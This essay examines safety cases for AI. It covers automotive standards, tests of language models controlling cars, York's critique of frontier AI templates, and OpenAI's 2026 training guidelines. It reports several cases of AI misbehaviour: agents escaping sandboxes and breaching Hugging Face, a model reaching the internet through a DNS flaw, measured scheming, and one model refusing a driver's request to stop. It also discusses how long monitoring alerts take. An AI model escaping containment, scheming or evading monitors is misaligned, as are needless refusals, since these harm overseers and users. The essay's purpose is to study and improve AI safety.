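A carmaker that builds a purchased AI model into a car has much the same problem as the eye hospital, because the company that trained the model holds most of the evidence about it. The car industry has two documents that deal with AI in vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, which help a carmaker organise a safety argument. Neither can oblige a supplier to share its evidence, and ISO/PAS 8800 has no clause devoted to models trained by someone else.

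### Two voluntary documents

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is 172 pages of guidance on safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles. PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, a type of document that ISO can issue sooner than a full international standard. A copy costs 227 Swiss francs.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts two older standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, such as whether a working camera can pick out a pedestrian in fog. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to software that estimates a battery's remaining charge. The engineers first decide which parts ISO 26262 can cover as it stands, then use ISO/PAS 8800 for the AI model and the system directly around it. They don't need ISO 21448, because the estimate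 doesn't depend on complex sensors.

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It first came out in April 2020, and the current third edition added trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The standard sets out what a company's safety case has to address but lets the company choose the technology. "We're not standardizing the product," Philip Koopman, the engineer who worked with UL to develop it, said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

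Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires a company to follow them. The scope of UL 4600 (UL, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2023) is limited to driving that nobody is expected to supervise. It would not cover a model that reads road signs for an attentive driver, but ISO/PAS 8800 would.

ISO has already marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision. It received a proposal for a new series in March 2026 and registered the first two parts as projects on 7 October 2026. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the vocabulary, and *Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts will cover particular methods, such as machine learning. The scopes of the first two parts do not mention pretrained models.

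### What the public text covers

ISO publishes the contents list and introduction of ISO/PAS 8800 for free but charges for the requirements. Without buying the document, readers can see which topics have a clause but not what those clauses require. The table combines ISO's published contents list with the fuller headings in ISO's draft of August 2024.

| Topic | Where it appears | Consequence for a purchased model |
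|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models, reused models, suppliers | No heading names them | The carmaker has to work from the general clauses on data, testing and assurance arguments |
| Fine-tuning | The draft lists "transfer learning", which means reusing what a model learned on one task for another, in an annex | The annex is informative, so it offers advice and sets no requirements |
| Tools | Clause 15, on confidence in AI development software | The carmaker can assess its own fine-tuning software, but not the software that the supplier used |
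| Updates | Clause 14, which includes retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment | This suits updates that the carmaker controls; a supplier may change a hosted model by itself |
| AI outside the vehicle | The scope includes its effects on the car and excludes its development | If the car contacts a model over the internet, the carmaker still has to manage the model's mistakes |

The document also gives no specific guidance on tools that themselves use AI. For example, a carmaker might use a large model to label the pictures on which it trains a smaller model. The large model would then influence every car that runs the smaller one, even though it isn't installed in the cars.

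The committee concentrates on principles for building a separate argument for each project, rather than detailed rules for every kind of model. It explains in the introduction that AI has too many applications, and changes too quickly, for anyone to specify what would make the remaining risk acceptable in every case. A carmaker is therefore free to use a pretrained model, but has to work out what evidence would be enough.

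Some of the principles fit such a model poorly. The clause on deriving requirements for machine learning concentrates on supervised learning from labelled examples, whereas a large language model learns most of its abilities by predicting the next piece of text in material from the web. Engineers also need to define the model's possible inputs, which *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists among the starting points for AI safety requirements. A pedestrian detector's inputs are camera images within certain limits of light and weather, but the inputs of a model that also accepts language include anything a passenger might say.

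The carmaker needs numerical targets for the model before it can use much of the guidance. Hazard analysis is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, so someone has to derive an error rate for the AI component from a tolerable risk for the whole car. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the existing standards don't provide a way to do this for cars that drive themselves but need a person to take over when asked.

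A language model also needs to do what the driver means. ISO/PAS 8800 calls this value alignment, but *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) found only a few short sections about it. One suggested measure is reward modelling, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. This takes a lot of computing power, and the supplier usually has to do it. Another is to specify values, which for a closed model mostly means writing instructions in plain text and hoping that the model follows them. Feakins and colleagues repeat Bloomfield and Rushby's comparison of this to a fox guarding the henhouse.

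UL 4600 leaves more to the company. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that under the standard, a vehicle counts as safe if its remaining risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case", so whoever writes the safety case also decides what safe means. To limit this freedom, the standard has long lists of "prompt elements", which are points the writer should consider. One highly recommended element is to add up the risks of the whole vehicle. If a company accepts one death per billion miles from each of 50 hazards, for example, the total is one death every 20 million miles.

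Koopman and Widen write about autonomous vehicles in general, not language models, but adding up the risks would be a demanding test for a general-purpose model because it can fail in so many unrelated ways. UL's public descriptions of UL 4600 mention machine learning but are too general to show what the standard requires of a pretrained model or its supplier. Semiconductor Engineering's *UL 4600*, which predates the first edition, lists tool qualification among the planned topics. But since UL 4600 defines safety for the vehicle as a whole, the risk from a purchased model still counts towards the vehicle's total.

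### Components for an unknown car

Carmakers buy many parts from suppliers who sell the same part to several customers. ISO 26262 allows for this with a four-step process for developing a "safety element out of context", a component developed for assumed conditions of use because the supplier doesn't yet know the real ones.

1. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car, including what the component will have to do and which dangers it could contribute to.
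2. It derives safety requirements from those assumptions and develops the component to meet them.
3. It gives the carmaker the component, the assumptions and the evidence.
4. The carmaker compares each assumption with the actual car. If one is false, somebody has to change the design or repeat part of the analysis.

McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor. One of them advised on a flat motor that carmakers could install in several ways. A car might have one motor at each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel. A rear-wheel-drive car might have a single motor on the axle or one at each rear wheel.

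The effect of a motor fault depends on the car's motor layout. If a single motor on the rear axle suddenly delivers full power, the car surges forward. If the motor drives only the left rear wheel, the same fault may also turn the car to the right. In a car with four motors, software might compensate with the other three. The supplier has to analyse every layout, although each customer will use only one. McDermid and colleagues say this is more complex than analysing an actual design.

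A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor has positions, but the more basic problem is that its developer has probably never carried out step 1. A company that trains a model to chat, write code and describe photographs has no reason to record assumptions about braking distances. Steps 3 and 4 depend on such assumptions, so a carmaker can't treat the model as a safety element out of context merely because the supplier developed it without a car in mind.

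The carmaker might instead argue that the model is already proven in use. Safety standards allow this argument for older components, but *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) points out that they require the software to be identical, down to the binary file, and the user to have a long record of its operation. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the record from before fine-tuning would not count. Even an unmodified model would lack a relevant record, because a billion conversations with office workers reveal little about how it reads a road sign in the rain.

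### A carmaker fine-tunes a model

Suppose a carmaker wants its cars to drive themselves on motorways, including through roadworks. Temporary signs can carry messages that engineers can't list in advance, such as "lane 2 closed after bridge". So the carmaker buys a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text. It fine-tunes the model on photographs of roadworks and uses it to tell the car's planning software which lanes are open. The worst hazardous event is that the car enters a closed lane where people are working.

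| What the carmaker must show | What it can test itself | What it needs from the supplier | What an independent check could make unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads signs accurately enough to protect the workers | Accuracy on new photographs and on a test track | Whether the original training data contained the test photographs | Proof of an extremely low error rate |
| The training data suits the task | The range of signs, weather and countries in its own photographs | The sources of the original data and any known gaps | Much of the history of the original data |
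| Fine-tuning has not damaged other abilities | The same tests before and after fine-tuning | Known side effects, and the supplier's own tests so that the carmaker can repeat them | An explanation of every side effect |
| The answer arrives in time | The slowest responses on the car's own computer | For a hosted model, a guaranteed response time | Dependence on the model for emergency braking |
| The model in the car is the one that passed the tests | A comparison of the installed files, if it has them | A fixed version, or notice of every change | Nothing: the carmaker still needs to know which version it tested |

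The third row is easy to underestimate because fine-tuning adjusts a network that already does many other things, and the carmaker can test only the effects it thinks of. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Qi and others that fine-tuning on apparently harmless data could have unintended consequences. For example, teaching a model to read German roadworks signs might make it worse at recognising a police officer's hand signals.

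The carmaker's options depend on whether the supplier releases the weights. With a copy of the weights, the carmaker can install the model in the car, keep the version fixed and run as many tests as it likes, but it still won't know what the supplier trained the model on. If the supplier keeps the weights on its own servers, the carmaker also needs promises about response times and updates, and the car needs a plan for when it loses its connection, as it may in a tunnel.

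The last column depends on a guard, such as a radar system the carmaker could add that brakes for an obstacle in the lane, whatever the model has reported. Suppose the carmaker will tolerate the hazardous event once in 100 million hours of driving, and a car meets roadworks once every ten hours. Without a guard, the model must not send the car into an occupied lane more than once in ten million encounters with roadworks. To show this with 95% confidence, the carmaker would need about 30 million test encounters without a failure.

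If the radar system misses at most one obstacle in 10,000, the model has to be right in only 999 of every 1,000 encounters, which the company can show with about 3,000 tests. The radar system itself needs about 30,000 tests, but engineers have much more experience of testing radar systems. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) makes a similar case for a monitor that checks an AI system's behaviour against formal rules while it runs. Under ISO 26262, engineers could treat the monitor as a safety mechanism and verify it, even though they can't fully verify the AI.

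The arithmetic works only if the two systems fail independently. If heavy snow covers the signs and also blocks the radar, the radar might miss one obstacle in 100 in the encounters where the model is wrong. The hazardous event would then happen 100 times as often as the company tolerates. The radar also doesn't protect against an open trench, because a trench is a gap in the road rather than an obstacle on it. The company would need another kind of check for trenches, or much stronger evidence about the model. The radar system needs its own hazard analysis too, because if it brakes hard for a plastic bag, the vehicle may be hit from behind.

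### Tests on language models that drive

Feakins and colleagues, one of whom works at Jaguar Land Rover, tried to build part of a safety case for Talk2Drive, an open-source program for controlling a car by voice. Speech-recognition software turns the driver's words into text, a language model chooses an action, and a short script carries it out. The team read 30 commands for motorways, junctions and car parks into a laptop's microphone, and repeated them for each of four commercial models.

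| Model | Average time from speech to action | Longest time | Agreement with a simple keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 seconds for the model alone | 105 seconds | 19 of 30 |

At 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 60 metres in the fastest model's average response time and three and a half kilometres in the longest delay. The team concluded that models which reason at length before they answer are "entirely unsuitable for automotive contexts". That goes further than the evidence, which comes from one such model in one set-up. The team gave up on a second because it was too slow. A long delay would rule out using a model for steering but might not matter for choosing a car park.

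The last column measures agreement with the keyword rule, not correct driving. The rule answered "Please speed up" with a change to the left lane, and all four models agreed with it. The comparison between models is rough because the team spoke the commands again for each model, and the speech recogniser made more mistakes in some runs than in others. In one run it turned an English sentence into Welsh. Feakins and colleagues say they wanted to show that certain failures can happen, not how often, and 30 commands are enough to show that they can.

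In the most striking failure, the driver said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four models, replied that it could not assist with the request. In another case, the driver asked the car to slow down and move to the right, but the speech recogniser passed on no words and Claude Opus 4.5 moved the car to the left. A better model might avoid this error, but so would a few lines of ordinary code that reject an empty command.

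Feakins and colleagues arranged these results in a GSN argument about delayed steering. They used ISO/PAS 8800 for delays caused by misalignment and ISO 21448 for delays caused by slow responses. They had to leave both branches incomplete. One missing piece was the safety monitor, because they could not say how it would work.

Some newer systems leave less room for such a monitor. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and instructions and produces the driving actions itself. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommended allowing machine learning only in separate components, because engineers can't apply most of their safety techniques to a system that learns the task end to end. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a way to write safety cases for these models. It starts with the hazard analysis that carmakers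 already use and adds the instructions a passenger might give. One example is a passenger telling the car to reverse while a pedestrian is behind it.

The method has two main templates, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Yu and colleagues apply them to SimLingo, a research system, in nine situations such as overtaking and turning round. Their safety case covers SimLingo in a driving simulator, where it relies on a camera and other road users behave randomly, so the case can't support a claim about real roads. The templates cover how the car responds to instructions, so they don't help a carmaker find out how a supplier trained the model.

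Together, the two studies make refusal hard for a carmaker to assess. Yu and colleagues need a car that refuses to reverse into a pedestrian, but Feakins and colleagues found a model that refused to stop. Suppliers train general-purpose models to refuse requests that could be harmful in a conversation, but this doesn't establish that the models will refuse the right requests on a road. The carmaker would have to test both whether the model obeys requests it should refuse and whether it refuses requests it should obey. For stopping, the carmaker could avoid this problem by giving the passenger a button that bypasses the model.

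## What do safety engineers say the frontier templates leave out?

The frontier researchers who proposed safety cases in 2024 cited their use in other industries as support. Clymer and colleagues mentioned six British industries that used them, and Buhl and colleagues named nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record supports using safety cases only if developers also adopt the methods that produced it. They say frontier researchers have mostly failed to do this, and give specific examples, some more convincing than others.

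### The argument from other industries

Feakins and colleagues reconstruct the frontier researchers' reasoning as an argument that safety-critical industries use safety cases and have techniques that would also help with frontier AI, so developers of frontier AI should use safety cases too. If nobody carries those techniques over, their usefulness gives the conclusion no support. Similarly, a hospital that adopted the pilot's pre-flight checklist because of aviation's safety record, but had its surgeons fill it in after each operation, could no longer cite that record in its favour.

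This is a good argument, but Feakins and colleagues state it in a form that applies only if developers adopt none of the relevant techniques. They list 13 documents from the frontier side and acknowledge that every article among them draws on safety-critical methods or literature in some form. Goemans and colleagues, for example, used CAE notation and defeaters in their cyber template. The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that the record of safety cases in other industries counts in favour of a frontier safety case only as far as it resembles theirs.

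Frontier researchers could also defend safety cases without relying on the experience of other industries. A safety case makes the developer responsible for showing that a model is safe, which may be a good rule for AI whether or not it has made oil platforms safer. Researchers may need this defence, since Habli and colleagues concede that the older industries adopted the method without conclusive evidence that it worked.

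### Development, release and afterwards

According to Feakins and colleagues, an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. Engineers do test aircraft, for example by checking what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but testing is one step among many. They think frontier researchers rely too heavily on it, as when a developer tests a finished model, finds no dangerous behaviour and concludes that the model can be released.

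Safety engineers want the safety case to start before training. At that stage, managers might ask whether a new design would hide the model's reasoning from the people who monitor it, and developers might keep material about weapons out of the training data. The safety case would record these decisions and the reasons for them, and it would stay in use until the company withdrew the model.

The criticism fits Clymer and colleagues well. Their abstract mentions decisions to train AI systems as well as to deploy them, but they "specifically focus on deployment decisions" and say only that others could adapt the framework to training. It fits Buhl and colleagues less well, because they say developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and they define development as designing, training, fine-tuning and applying safeguards. METR also found that companies'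 safety policies typically place checks before deployment, during training and after deployment. So frontier safety work did consider training, but its early templates made little use of evidence from it.

*Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025), by Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at AISI, discusses steps during development and suggests separate components such as a "pretraining safety case". Feakins and colleagues object that this splits up a process whose parts affect one another. The objection is odd coming from York, because the BIG argument also consists of modules. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which draws on Assurance 2.0, calls it typical safety practice to use component safety cases within a larger one. A separate pretraining case does no harm if the later cases use its results. For example,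 if one team couldn't remove all the weapons material from the training data, the team that designs the filters needs to know.

Feakins and colleagues make a better point about organisations. They read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a developer's culture matter only for less capable systems. They reply that culture may matter more as systems become more capable and harder to understand. A later resignation shows why a reviewer might care about culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports and left in 2026. Robinson said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the remedy had to include culture as well as rules. One resignation is limited evidence about a whole company, but the lead writer's view of it is relevant to anyone relying on those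 reports.

### Hazards and the risk that remains

Frontier templates often start with an already chosen catastrophe, and Feakins and colleagues ask who chose it and what that choice leaves out. Frontier researchers can answer that they narrowed the subject deliberately. Goemans and colleagues, for instance, openly limited their template to cyberattacks. A safety case about one danger is legitimate as long as nobody presents it as covering the whole model.

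An author can also miss hazards within the chosen subject. The RobotCorp safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* includes an inability argument about scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. It argues that scheming can't cause harm if the model lacks stealth and situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. A comparison with the engineering literature calls it surprising that nobody had shown that every route to harm requires both abilities. For example, an agent doesn't need stealth to copy itself openly to another computer when nobody is reading the logs. The full RobotCorp case divides the argument by route to harm and adds controls for each, which closes the gap.

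Feakins and colleagues also want developers to document the residual risk and name a person who has reviewed and accepted it. The named person is the missing part. Buhl and colleagues and Clymer and colleagues had both given example limits for acceptable risk, and Feakins and colleagues say that residual risk is implicit in developers' system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and safeguards.

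They illustrate the process with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

1. The developer finds that the model knows about such weapons because its training data covers related topics. The data is too large for anyone to remove this knowledge completely.
2. The developer trains the model on people's judgments of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.
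3. The developer adds "deliberative alignment", which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
4. The risk owner decides whether to accept that the human feedback has made the model more inclined to flatter its users.

Step 4 concerns the wrong risk, flattery. The residual risk is the chance that the model still helps someone build a weapon, and the example omits who accepts that risk and how large it is. Flattery is a side effect of one of the controls, and it needs an owner too. In Step 1, Feakins and colleagues also give up on the data too soon. They mention elsewhere that developers can filter it, and removing most of the dangerous material would be worthwhile even if some remained.

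Their other example is an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, used deliberative alignment to cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. But the figures measure how often a model misbehaved in tests, and a risk owner needs to know how much harm to expect. A model that performs a million tasks a day and schemes in 1% of them would scheme 10,000 times a day. That might be harmless if the model only drafts emails, but disastrous if it can change the code of its own monitoring system.

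### Notation, standards and risk cases

The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues includes the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. One of the complaints from Feakins and colleagues at York is that the template supports this claim directly with evidence, without an argument linking the two. As a point about notation, this objection is too strict, because the template uses Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which allows writers to omit the argument where the step from evidence to claim is obvious.

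But this step is far from obvious. The template relies on monitoring after release, which reveals an attack only once it has started and so can't show that there is no risk of one. Writing the argument out would probably have meant weakening the claim to something like "the developer would notice a novel attack in time to limit the damage". Feakins and colleagues identified a real fault, but it lies more in the reasoning than in the diagram.

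Feakins and colleagues also criticise Clymer and colleagues for suggesting that regulators could turn safety-case arguments into "hard standards". Safety cases developed as an alternative to fixed rules, and they fear that this would bring the rules back. That would be a real danger if a developer could pass a fixed test and skip the argument. Yet the same paper asks for industry standards to support frontier safety levels. A standard could specify how to test a model's knowledge of biology, for example, and leave the developer to argue that the test covers the relevant dangers. So Feakins and colleagues should object only to hard standards that replace the argument.

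York's weakest complaint is about risk cases, which argue that a system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues briefly suggested that reviewers read one alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. Neither point shows that reviewers would be worse off reading both. Bloomfield and Rushby, who are also safety engineers, recommend publishing counter-cases for much the same purpose.

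### York's example by York's standards

Feakins and colleagues offer their own GSN argument to show how a frontier safety case could look. It covers CBRN weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals during training but has others. In outline:

- **Goal**: the frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact.
  - **Hazardous event**: deceptive alignment.
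    - **Strategy**: argue over controls in development, in deployment and after deployment.
      - **Solutions**: published research on deception, monitoring and training methods.
  - **Hazardous event**: CBRN capabilities.
    - **Strategy**: argue over controls in the same three stages.
      - **Solutions**: published research on filtering data and blocking dangerous requests.

The division into stages improves on the 2024 templates because a reviewer can see at once if a developer has strong filters after release but did nothing about the training data. The example otherwise has the faults that York finds in frontier work. Its top goal covers only catastrophes, although Feakins and colleagues criticise frontier researchers for omitting lesser harms. They also say that safety management always begins by scoping the system and its context, but their example doesn't specify a model or use.

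The top goal also doesn't follow from what supports it. Feakins and colleagues say they chose two of many possible hazardous events, so a developer could control both and still cause a catastrophe through a cyberattack. The argument needs either a claim that the list is complete or a narrower goal limited to those two events.

The evidence is the most serious problem. Feakins and colleagues say that a solution in GSN refers to data or results, but their own solutions cite research papers and a 2022 forum post titled *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. A paper showing that a filter worked on one model doesn't show that it works on another company's model, or that the company has installed it. Goemans and colleagues at least specified the test report that a developer would have to supply. Feakins and colleagues call their example basic and plan to develop it, which is reasonable, but the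 frontier researchers also called their work sketches and templates.

### Do safety cases make researchers reason badly?

Some AI researchers object to the safety case method itself. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argued that writing a safety case would harm researchers' judgment, because they would be trying to argue that a model was safe. He thought this would be made worse because the company would probably go ahead even without a good safety case, and would want the document to make the company look as good as possible.

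He proposed that companies publish risk reports, which would collect the evidence for and against catastrophic risk, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and risks that nobody can rule out. A report would not need to conclude that the risk was high or low. Outside experts with no financial interest in the company would check the report and comment publicly on anything the company removed before publication.

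Greenblatt considered the objection that this gives up the burden of proof. If a company hides evidence or doesn't look for it, "we found no compelling evidence of danger" sounds like permission to continue. Saying instead that "the company can't show that its model is safe" would sound like a reason to stop. He agreed that the burden should be on developers, but he expected them to respond with bad safety cases, and he doubted that people would take strong action just because a safety case was poor. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, he had written that once AI is very powerful, a good safety case might require a thorough argument that the company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its whole lifetime is below 0.25%.

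Feakins and colleagues answer that Greenblatt is really describing "paper safety", a known failure in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision someone has already made. They say a properly done safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, which is what he wants. They also overstate his view when they report him as saying that safety cases are not useful tools. He thought it plausible that developers should write one, include it in the risk report and let others criticise it.

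York's answer deals with when the evidence is gathered, but Greenblatt worried mainly about who gathers it and what they hope to find. A team that works on a safety case for three years has more chances to find a problem than a team that writes one in the week before release, but it also risks losing three years' work if it reports the problem. A risk case written by another team would help by putting a critic inside the process, but York rejects risk cases.

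Dillon Bowen and colleagues made a different criticism in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025). They wrote that under the Ministry of Defence's 1997 standards, "safety evaluations only need to confirm a single compelling safety case", after which "testing can stop". A developer could therefore test a model either with or without its safeguards, whichever made the better argument. Feakins and colleagues call this effectively a straw man. The Ministry has detailed requirements for managing equipment throughout its life, and engineers keep reassessing military systems until they are decommissioned. Feakins and colleagues suggest that Bowen and colleagues may have formed their impression from frontier safety cases. This is possible but hard to establish.

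York is right that a safety case doesn't end the testing, but the recommendation by Bowen and colleagues doesn't depend on their reading of the standard. Suppose a model gives useful help with 40 of 100 dangerous requests without safeguards and two with them. The first figure describes what a criminal could get by stealing the model or defeating the safeguards, and the second describes ordinary use. A risk owner who sees only one figure can't judge what the safeguards contribute or how much depends on them.

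### A break-in before release

During a pre-release evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing.

A safety case that covered only the decision to release a model would not have applied. OpenAI's rules also focused on later stages. The risk assessments in its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* were for models it had deployed externally, and in some cases for internal use if a model might circumvent oversight. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for models at its highest level, Critical. On 7 August, after the break-in, OpenAI judged that its Astra model might have reached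 that level in cybersecurity.

The incident strongly supports York's complaint about the focus on release. It doesn't show that a safety case would have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI could have written one that relied on the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain the agents. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, when the company later replayed the recorded activity through its improved monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point where the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

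That is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the test. A second incident tested the monitoring more fairly. During training in September, containment failed again when a model exploited a mistake in the settings of the domain name system, which translates web addresses, and reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

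Engineers can study this kind of failure with STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. It covers problems with control as well as broken parts. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, then ask how each command could be unsafe. For the command "pause the training run", they would ask about four possibilities.

- Nobody gives the command. The monitor may miss the escape, or the engineer on duty may dismiss the alert.
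- Someone gives it when it does harm. If the system keeps pausing harmless runs, staff may make it less sensitive.
- It comes too late, after the agents have reached another company's computers.
- It ends too soon. The team restarts the run before anyone has closed the gap in the sandbox.

The third possibility applies to the rules OpenAI announced in August. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore have about an hour to act even if everyone follows the rules. That would have been short enough in July, but a faster agent might need less time. An STPA team would ask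 OpenAI to justify or shorten the 30-minute limits.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement-learning runs after the break-in. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that such a case can be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

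The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI Publishes Safety Guidelines for AI Training") that the documentation should cover the training itself, the containment of the model and live monitoring. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run.

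| York's criticism | What OpenAI's guidelines contain | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety cases concentrate on release | A safety argument before a frontier run starts or continues | Decisions made before reinforcement learning, such as the choice of data and architecture |
| Hazard identification is thin | A dissent report; repeated attempts to break the sandbox | How to find new kinds of misbehaviour, since the monitors have to catch known kinds |
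| Nobody owns the residual risk | A senior leader who answers for the safety case and any incident | How much risk is acceptable, and whether outsiders who might be harmed have a say |
| Safety cases can become paperwork | A plan to pause related runs if a new problem undermines the argument; automatic pauses when nobody answers an urgent alert | Whether the company will follow its own rules when a pause is expensive |

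The dissent report is close to the risk case that York rejected. It also partly answers Greenblatt, since at least one person now has the job of arguing that the run is dangerous, but that person and everyone with a veto work for the company.

The guidelines reverse the gap that York found in 2024. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that they cover reinforcement learning but exclude both internal and external deployment. York wants a single argument that runs through all these stages, so that a weakness in training affects the conditions for release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, moves closer to this. It says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it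 can't yet be confident that the model is aligned. OpenAI also says that it now trains frontier models without live internet access, in an attempt to remove a hazard that earlier measures only managed.

A safety case has to explain why the safeguards are sufficient together and how they could all fail for the same reason, which a list of safeguards does not do. The guidelines have a heading on the completeness of residual risk, but the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, worried that they proceed by enumeration and doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. York's central complaint therefore still partly applies. OpenAI has adopted much of the process that York asked for, but it describes the argument that should connect the parts as something still to work towards.

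Outsiders will examine some of the claims. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other groups, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Testing the first claim requires the kind of development evidence that York said was missing. Apollo can publish unfavourable conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, so readers may have to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence for them.

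## How good is the evidence that established safety practice works?

Feakins and colleagues rely on the safety record of older industries when they urge AI developers to adopt those industries' methods. That record supports their advice only if the industries became safer, safety cases helped make them safer, and the same methods would work on AI. There is good evidence that some of the industries are safe, but hardly anyone has tested whether safety cases helped make them so.

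In the BIG paper, Habli and colleagues at York acknowledge that industries adopt safety cases because of their "face validity", meaning that the method looks as if it should work, "rather than conclusive evidence of their utility". Habli, Alexander and Hawkins were blunter in an earlier paper, *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, where they called the evidence base "poor" and warned that the field risked "a crisis of legitimacy" without better evidence.

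### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire during a routine mission over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009), writes in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

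The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *The Nimrod Review*). The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000 (Pennington, *Normalisation of Deviance*).

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". In his explanation, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork, and it missed the key dangers. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed other faults, including obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and neglect of its age. Age matters because a record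 of successful flying is reassuring only if the aircraft is still in much the same condition.

MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says the inquiry into the Nimrod aircraft accident named the use of safety cases as a major contributor. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, was less critical of safety cases than that suggests. He thought a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases".

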